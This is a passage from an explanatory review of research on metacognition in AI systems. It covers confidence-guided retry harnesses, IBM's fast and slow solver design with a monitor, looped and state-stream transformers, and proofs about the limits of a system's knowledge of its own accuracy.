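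| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Review and revise the answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Force longer reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, best one chosen by a scoring model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, combined by a language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

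The harness had the highest accuracy and cost less than always making four attempts, but it cost 2.7 times as much as a single attempt. Ordinary review improved accuracy more per dollar, gaining about 4 points for an extra 16 cents per question, compared with the harness's 8.6 points for an extra 49 cents.

It is less clear whether the improvement came from using the model's confidence. In a smaller test on 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44 per cent and the harness scored 47. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7. With so few questions, the 1.3-point difference between the harness and random retries could easily be due to chance.

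In the same test, the ratings did help the harness decide when to stop. When it accepted the first answer, that answer was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when it stopped at random. But choosing well which questions to retry only helps if a later attempt succeeds. Four attempts per question produced at least one right answer on only 53 of the 100 questions, so even a harness that always picked the best of the four could not have scored higher than 53 per cent.

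Confidence was also much better at distinguishing between problems than between answers to the same problem. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.27 across problems, but typically only 0.05 across attempts at the same problem. The model seems to have rated mainly how hard the problem was, the same weakness Xia and colleagues found in many confidence measures. When the first rating was low, the harness raised accuracy from 16 to 42 per cent, but when it was high, accuracy fell from 67 to 64 per cent.

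The main experiment used only Sonnet 4.6, the one model of the nine whose ratings passed all six tests of discrimination and calibration. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated, a problem that a fitted classifier can largely correct. Gemma 4's ratings before solving had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, and a harness can only use monitoring that the model already has.

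### IBM's fast solver, slow solver and monitor

SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") has a separate component for monitoring. Bergamaschi Ganapini and Campbell (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, based the design on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Its fast solver relies on past experience, while its slow solver reasons about the problem or searches for the best solution.

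*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) describes a system in which a fast solver passes its solution and its confidence to a metacognitive module. The slow solver runs only when this module calls it. The module is not built on the assumption that the slow solver is always better, because the fast one may do well on tasks it has handled many times.

In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article for IBM, Brodsky explains that keeping the monitor separate would let a company change the rules for evaluating answers, for example to suit another country's laws, without retraining the solvers. Francesca Rossi, one of the project's leaders, says that one or two rounds of feedback to the fast solver are often enough.

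The monitor has a cost of its own, though. Let f be the cost of the fast solver, m the cost of monitoring its answer, s the cost of the slow solver, and e the share of questions that go on to the slow solver. The system is cheaper than always using the slow solver when

f + m + e × s < s

Suppose the fast solver costs 1 cent per question, the slow one costs 10 cents, and a fifth of the questions need the slow one. If monitoring costs 1 cent per question, the average cost is 4 cents. If monitoring costs more than 7 cents, sending every question straight to the slow solver would be cheaper. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for metacognition as a general design principle, express the same trade-off as a formula that adds a system's errors, running costs and controller complexity. They think a controller can often lower this total, but say researchers still need to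 work out when.

In 2025, IBM researchers tested a version for language models, SOFAI-LM. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used an ordinary model with eight billion parameters, Granite 3.3, as the fast solver and a reasoning model of the same size, based on DeepSeek R1, as the slow one. One task was to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. The metacognitive module scored each attempt:

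score = connections between different colours / all connections

If 9 of 12 connections join points of different colours, the score is 0.75. The module then lists the three conflicts and prompts the fast model to try again. If the fast model has not succeeded after a set number of attempts, or has stopped improving, the module calls the reasoning model. In the other task, repairing faulty programs, the module ran each repair on hidden tests.

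| Task | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring networks of 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Repairing Python programs | 37% | 70% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 40% | 73% |

These are large gains, but the module calculates or tests whether an answer is right instead of judging how likely it is to be right. The reasoning model worked alone, without the list of conflicts or the failed tests, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from dividing the work between fast and slow solvers. A fairer test would give the reasoning model the same feedback. The paper is also inconsistent about which system took less time.

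Khandelwal and colleagues found that what a monitor should pass on to the reasoning model depended on the task. The reasoning model did best in the colouring task when it saw only the original problem, but in the programming task it did better when it also saw the fast model's attempts. They suggest that a faulty program needs only a local repair, so an earlier attempt is a good place to start, whereas a faulty colouring may need changing throughout.

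Most questions put to a chatbot have no exact checker, so the monitor has to estimate whether an answer is right, and it can be wrong too. Chuprov and colleagues also note that accurate error detection can still make a system worse if the system replaces the rejected answers with poor ones.

### Networks that repeat or carry over their internal states

Some researchers have altered the way a transformer passes information through its layers, in the hope of better reasoning or self-monitoring.

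Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, altered Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, without any further training. In the altered version, each layer stores its output and mixes a little of it into its next computation:

mixed state = (1 − α) × new state + α × stored state

The best results usually came with α at 0.027, meaning that 2.7 per cent of the mixture was old. At 50 per cent, the model got stuck repeating words. The altered network also makes several passes, usually two to four, before the program chooses each token.

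Aviss reports that the altered model did substantially better than the original on two reasoning tests, scoring 89 per cent on school mathematics and 91 per cent on science questions. She also believes that it showed signs of metacognition, but the evidence is mostly single replies. For example, when she asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", the original model answered two. With two passes per token, the altered model went through the word letter by letter, mistakenly counted one R for the letter S, and still gave the correct total of three. Aviss suggests that it may have corrected its error internally. But the model's list adds up to four, so it may not have used the list. With four passes per token, it answered four.

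Other examples show changes in style. Aviss asked the models how they would handle doubts about their understanding while teaching someone to paint. The original model told a first-person story, while the altered model wrote a plan with phrases such as "I'd ask my student". Such a plan is little evidence of whether the model can recognise its own mistakes.

Both versions had identical parameters, and extra passes alone could not have changed the original network's replies, because repeated passes through it produced the same states each time. But the altered version used more computation for each token, and the original might have gained as much by spending that computation on longer reasoning or on a vote between several answers.

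Looped language models pass each token through the same block of layers several times. They are either built this way from the start or converted through further training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the internal states of such models could predict whether the eventual answer would be right, before the model had committed to one. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. However, probes can often do this with ordinary models too, and the experiment does not show that the looped models used the signal themselves.

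*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) tested that more directly on Ouro, a family of looped models. With more loops, the models' judgements of their own answers came closer to what probes could detect, but partly because the probes got worse. The researchers also tried concept injection, and the model noticed a concept mainly when they injected it in the last loop. If the model had been examining each loop's results in the next loop, it should have noticed earlier injections too. So the extra loops did not give this model the continuous self-observation the researchers had expected.

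### Built-in parts or learned skills

Some arguments for building metacognition into AI systems do not depend on a new kind of network. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents can keep improving themselves only if they manage their own learning, which means knowing their abilities, deciding what to learn next and how, and evaluating whether their methods work. In most current systems, people fix these decisions in advance.

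They expect such fixed rules to fail when the subject changes, because a method for learning mathematics may not suit the control of a robot arm. They also expect them to fail when the agent changes, because it may outgrow a rule that once suited it. The classifier in Cao and colleagues' harness illustrates the second problem, since it would need refitting if a new version of Sonnet used the confidence scale differently.

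One of Liu and van der Schaar's examples is Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent built around a language model. Voyager keeps a library of skills it has learned, tracks what it can do and chooses its next task. It did better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a series designed by an expert, although it learned new skills by the same method in both cases. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions, whatever its internal structure, and they think many of the necessary abilities already exist in today's agents. Their argument therefore supports giving agents more responsibility for their learning, but it doesn't show that transformers are inadequate.

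Chuprov and colleagues argue that cheaper computation won't make metacognition unnecessary. Besides saving resources, they say, reasoning about uncertainty should make a system more robust at any size. They also argue that generating many answers and checking them afterwards is too slow for some uses, such as safety-critical systems that must act immediately. That is a good reason to want reliability estimates before an answer. But the argument about robustness depends on the disputed assumption that larger models won't learn to reason about uncertainty without a special design.

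Their main practical example is federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without sharing their data. A central server checks each computer's contribution and can reject any that looks faulty or malicious. This is a sensible use of monitoring and control, but it is very different from a language model judging its own answer.

*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* allows metacognition to be spread across a model, its search tools, its memory and the harness, as long as the system uses the resulting signals to decide what to do. On this view, Sonnet and its harness can have metacognitive control together even if Sonnet alone does not.

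Another possible explanation is that existing models mainly lack practice. Much of human metacognition consists of habits, such as stopping halfway through a problem to ask what is still uncertain, or checking a convenient conclusion twice. People do these things so automatically that they seldom write them down, so training text contains many finished arguments but few records of how the writers managed their thinking. That would explain why models manage their own thinking poorly, even if their architecture lacks nothing they need.

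If this is right, training with examples and rewards should bring the skills out, and to some extent it does. Tsui's models corrected many more errors after training on examples of correction, and Park and colleagues' small models learned to say much more accurately whether they knew an answer. Both studies used ordinary transformers. The case is weaker on transfer, because models trained to predict their accuracy mostly fell back on consistency when the subject was unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning may also be better at strengthening existing habits than at creating new ones.

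### A comparison with equal resources

To find out whether a new architecture is necessary, researchers would have to compare an altered design with an ordinary one while keeping everything else equal. Three things matter most:

- Training. Both models need the same data and the same rewards. Otherwise, the altered model might do better just because it saw more examples of people admitting mistakes. The ordinary model should also have the best training available, such as a reward for calibrated confidence, so that the architecture gets no credit for what training could have achieved.
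- Computation. If the altered model makes four passes for each token, the ordinary one should be able to spend the same amount on more parameters, longer reasoning or repeated answers.
- Accuracy. The models should answer about equally many questions correctly. If they don't, researchers need a measure that corrects for the difference, such as the M-ratio.

Researchers could then compare the models' discrimination, abstention and self-correction. They should also train several copies of each design, because two copies of the same network can differ by chance.

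If the altered design clearly outperformed the ordinary model, that would show that architecture helps, but a larger ordinary model or a better reward might still close the gap. Showing that a new architecture is necessary would require the advantage to persist across several model sizes and training methods. If the ordinary model did equally well, the new architecture would be unnecessary for that level of self-assessment.

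None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Aviss kept the parameters the same but not the computation. Khandelwal and colleagues gave one system an exact checker and the other none. The studies of looped models compare loops or signals within a model, not a looped model with an ordinary one of equal accuracy. Someone may have run a suitable comparison elsewhere, but the subject is young. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, who studied eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026), note that little is known about whether the loops improve the models' capabilities at all.

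### Can a system have a complete description of itself?

Some argue that self-knowledge has limits no design can remove. One simple argument is that a system cannot contain a complete description of itself, because that description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

This argument fails. Consider the following instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

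Anyone who follows the instruction prints all of it, including the part in quotation marks. There is no endless series because the quoted words are both the directions for what to print and the text to be printed. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that programs can obtain their own code in this way and then use it in any other computation.

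Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use this theorem to describe a program that can simulate and then improve itself. They compare it to the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which had a working part and a tape describing the whole machine. They suggest that a system needs something similar before it can keep improving itself without outside help.

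In their view, current language models fall short of this. A model's parameters determine its output but do not appear in the text it reads, so it has no complete description of the process that produces its answers. Other possible obstacles they list are the one-way flow of information through the layers and the limited number of steps in each pass. They say models have "quasi-introspection", meaning that models can monitor some of their states but lack full access to themselves.

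Zhang and colleagues present this as an assessment of current architectures, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem alone. The theorem shows what programs can do in principle. It does not rule out that a transformer could do it, or that an agent could obtain a useful description of itself through its tools. The paper does prove one general limit, that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program is an improvement.

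Most self-assessment also requires far less than complete access to one's own workings. People can often tell that they have forgotten a phone number, even though they cannot inspect their own neurons. Likewise, a model does not need to read its billions of parameters to recognise a doubtful answer if one reliable signal of doubt reaches the part of the process that chooses its words.

### A question that an accurate system cannot answer

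A stricter limit concerns what a system can safely conclude about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, which means that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "I don't know".
- People trust it, which means that they assume it is accurate.
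- It reasons at the human level, which means that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts work by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. It uses a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that contradicts whatever a system outputs about it. Suppose a system called A examines computer programs to determine whether each one stops on every input. Its possible outputs are "always stops", "does not always stop" and "don't know".

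Now someone writes a program called G. Its input consists of another program, P, and a record that is supposed to show, step by step, how A examined P. G does the following:

1. It checks every step of the record. If the record is not a genuine run of A on P, G stops.
2. It looks at A's conclusion. If the conclusion is not "always stops", G stops.
3. Otherwise, it checks that P can accept this same input, and stops if it cannot. If it can, G runs P on the input, waits for the result and gives a different result.

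Checking a finite record takes a finite time, so the only part of G that could go on for ever is the run of P in step 3. But G runs P only when A has concluded that P always stops. If A is accurate, P does stop, and so does G. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that G always stops.

Suppose A reached the same conclusion. There would then be a genuine record of A examining G and replying "always stops". Someone could give G this record, along with G itself as the program P. The record would pass the checks, so in step 3 G would run G on that same input and then give a different result. But both runs use the same program and input, so they must give the same result, which is a contradiction.

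So if A outputs "always stops" for G, it is wrong somewhere, and if it outputs "does not always stop", that is false. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know" or never answer, even though a person who trusts A can answer the question in a few lines.

A might be able to follow every step of this proof, and could even state that G always stops if A is accurate. But it cannot assume its own accuracy and answer that G always stops.

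Similar results hold for simpler tasks. Suppose a program runs A to predict whether the program will still be running after a million steps, and stops as soon as A outputs yes. If A outputs yes early enough for the program to stop before a million steps, A is wrong. An accurate A therefore can't output yes that early, and the program keeps running. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can see this at once, while A would need almost a million steps to reach the same conclusion.

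Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for calibration. The system may say "halts" with some probability, but on every program that probability must be within 0.25 of the true chance that the program stops. If such a system always finishes running, there is a program that provably stops at least 99 per cent of the time but on which the system must always abstain. This requirement is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns the average over many answers, so a model could be well calibrated on a large set of questions and still be unable to judge one program written to defeat it.

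### Other architectures, and people

The proof only requires A to be a program, because G needs to check a record of A's steps. A could be a transformer, a looped model or a language model with a harness and a separate monitor. Training A on the right answer for G would not escape the limit, because the result would be a new system, and someone could write a new version of G for it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one architecture over another.

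The proof also doesn't show how often a system will fail. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that their results concern the worst case, and that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The proof doesn't explain common hallucinations either. When a chatbot invents a thesis title, the question wasn't about its own accuracy, and another program could easily answer it correctly.

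Whether people have the same limit is an older question. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of statements that a machine of this kind cannot prove, so human thought must go beyond any machine. A central objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and prone to error, and they do not side with Lucas and Penrose.

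A person can face a similar puzzle. Suppose that Anna never says anything false, and consider the sentence "Anna will never say that this sentence is true". If she said that the sentence was true, she would make it false, so she never says it, and the sentence is therefore true. Anna cannot say so even if she understands exactly why, although her friends can. This is only a parallel, because the formal proof applies to programs, and philosophers disagree about whether a person's reasoning could be written as a program.

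In both cases, the outsiders succeed because they assume that someone else is reliable. If A makes mistakes, a person who trusts it may be wrong about G. The outsider could also be a second AI system. If it assumed A was accurate, it too could conclude that G always stops, but someone could then write another program that the second system could not judge.
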